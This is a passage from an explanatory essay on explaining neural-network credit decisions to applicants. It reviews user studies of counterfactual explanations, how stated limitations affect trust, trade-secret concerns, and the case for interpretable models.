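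To study how such mistakes arise, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people without machine-learning training about a neural network that scored credit applications. Seven assumed that the factors in a counterfactual were the most important ones. One participant treated a factor's absence from the counterfactual as evidence about its effect, and the applicant could make the same mistake about ethnicity. Two further explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes, and some participants used the new explanations to confirm what they already believed.

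The researchers then built a chatbot that tells users when an explanation cannot answer their question, explains why, and offers one that can. In a study of 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. The second letter likewise explains why the absence of ethnicity from the inputs does not settle the question, then describes a relevant test.

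Xuan and colleagues argue against listing every limitation at the start, because readers would have to work out which ones matter. This is a good reason to leave the fidelity figures to the full results, but a weaker reason to wait until an applicant asks about proxies before stating the limitation. An applicant who believes that ethnicity played no part has no reason to ask, so any letter that mentions ethnicity should include the limitation.

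Applicants may also need a simpler version of the numbers. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), most participants without a background in AI were uncomfortable with numerical metrics, and one suggestion was to write separate explanations for experts and lay users. Applicants may find a count such as "12 of the 200 districts" easier to understand than a confidence limit, but the bank should test this with them.

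Ranges may help more than single values. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Compared with people who saw no explanation, those who saw counterfactuals with ranges, which resemble the stable region on an explanation card, made significantly better estimates, while those who saw single-point counterfactuals or importance scores did not. But the explanation types did not differ significantly from one another, and none made people significantly better at predicting the AI's output.

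None of these experiments tested a statement that a protected attribute had no influence, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies of their cards to future work. A bank could run its own test by showing each letter to a different group and asking whether their letter proves that ethnicity had no effect, with "cannot tell" as one of the answers.

### Whether caveats weaken trust

The evidence suggests that stating limitations has little effect on trust. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. They warned one group that slightly blurring or rotating an image could greatly change the prediction. The information people received at the start had no significant effect on their overall trust in the system, after the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust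 and other differences.

The warning slightly affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance. The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in this match, and the introductory information explained about 3% more. A refused applicant usually sees only one decision, so they have little chance to learn from experience how reliable the system is.

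Explaining uncertainty may make little difference either. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' average confidence in their decisions was 5.78 out of 7, whether they received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty or no explanation. Their reported reliance on the AI also did not differ significantly. These results make it less likely that an honest letter would destroy applicants' trust, but they suggest that a caveat alone may not correct overconfidence.

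Lower trust would not always be bad. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, they performed best in the conditions they trusted least. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), users of an accurate classifier reported similar trust whether its explanations were faithful or random, but followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful. Reported trust is therefore a poor measure of a disclosure's quality. If applicants trust the first letter more because it falsely rules out proxies, it would be better for them to lose some of that trust.

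### Boilerplate and trade secrets

Caveats become boilerplate if the bank prints them whatever its tests find. "Automated systems may contain errors" would be true in every letter and would not inform the applicant. The sentence about 12 districts depends on this applicant's file and would have to change if the result changed. Günther and colleagues suggest filling text templates with computed values. That can work if the bank also has templates for unfavourable and missing results and the software cannot replace them with the reassuring version.

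The trade-secret objection is stronger, because a detailed explanation can help someone copy a model. An attacker can submit many applications and train another model on the answers. An explanation that is valid for a whole region reveals many answers at once, so the limits on an explanation card are useful to attackers as well as applicants.

Zhong and colleagues try to protect companies by making explanations narrower. If a model denies loans to everyone with an income below 5,000, their program might give the reason as "income below 5,000 and age 20 or under". They count this as faithful because the model denies everyone who meets both conditions. But age played no part in the decision, and an applicant would naturally think it did. A bank using this method should never add a protected attribute or a likely proxy as an extra condition, and should tell applicants that some of the listed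 conditions may be unnecessary.

Test results usually reveal less about the network than an explanation of a whole region. Knowing that the network refused one file in all 200 districts doesn't reveal its weights or its cut-off. The bank can give the applicant that result and share exact limits and test files only with an auditor or authority. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* argues that naming every reason for refusing access to a computer system could help an attacker probe the rules, but that for benefit claims the burden of repeated failed applications outweighs this concern.

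### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Günther and colleagues quote her description of post-hoc explanations as "misleading and often wrong". An interpretable model, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree, needs no surrogate, and so no check of local fidelity, because people can follow the rules that produce the decision.

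Rudin and her co-authors say in their paper with Zhong that modern algorithms can find small rule-based models about as accurate as black boxes. This answers the usual objection that a bank using such a model would lose accuracy and make more bad loans or unnecessary refusals. They also note that the most common models for financial risk scoring are already of an interpretable kind that adds up a separate effect for each input and can be converted into rules.

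The bank can test this on its own data by training both kinds of model and comparing them on applications neither has seen. If the interpretable model were one percentage point less accurate, it would make about 100 more mistakes in 10,000 decisions. The bank would have to weigh those mistakes against the benefit of knowing which criteria the model uses. The network may compare more favourably when the inputs are the words in letters or the pixels in photographs instead of a few named quantities.

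A middle option is a neural network trained with a strict limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes. Günther and colleagues cite work on such networks. The network would still be hard to interpret, but the limit could support guarantees about a region of inputs.

An interpretable model would let the bank rule out the direct use of ethnicity for every applicant, because anyone who reads the rules can see whether they mention it. Other inputs could still act as proxies, alone or in combination, but the bank would have far fewer combinations to check. A model with five inputs has only 31, compared with more than a million for a model with twenty. The bank would still need data on ethnicity to check them.

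The applicant may not benefit directly from this clarity. Zhong and colleagues designed their method for companies that keep interpretable models secret, so someone outside the bank would still have to inspect the rules. Even publishing the rules might not be enough. The 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues used only interpretable models, and when participants saw the model itself, half misjudged a statement they could have checked against it.

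A bank that switches to an interpretable model should keep a copy of the old network, because it will need it for any test of this applicant's refusal.
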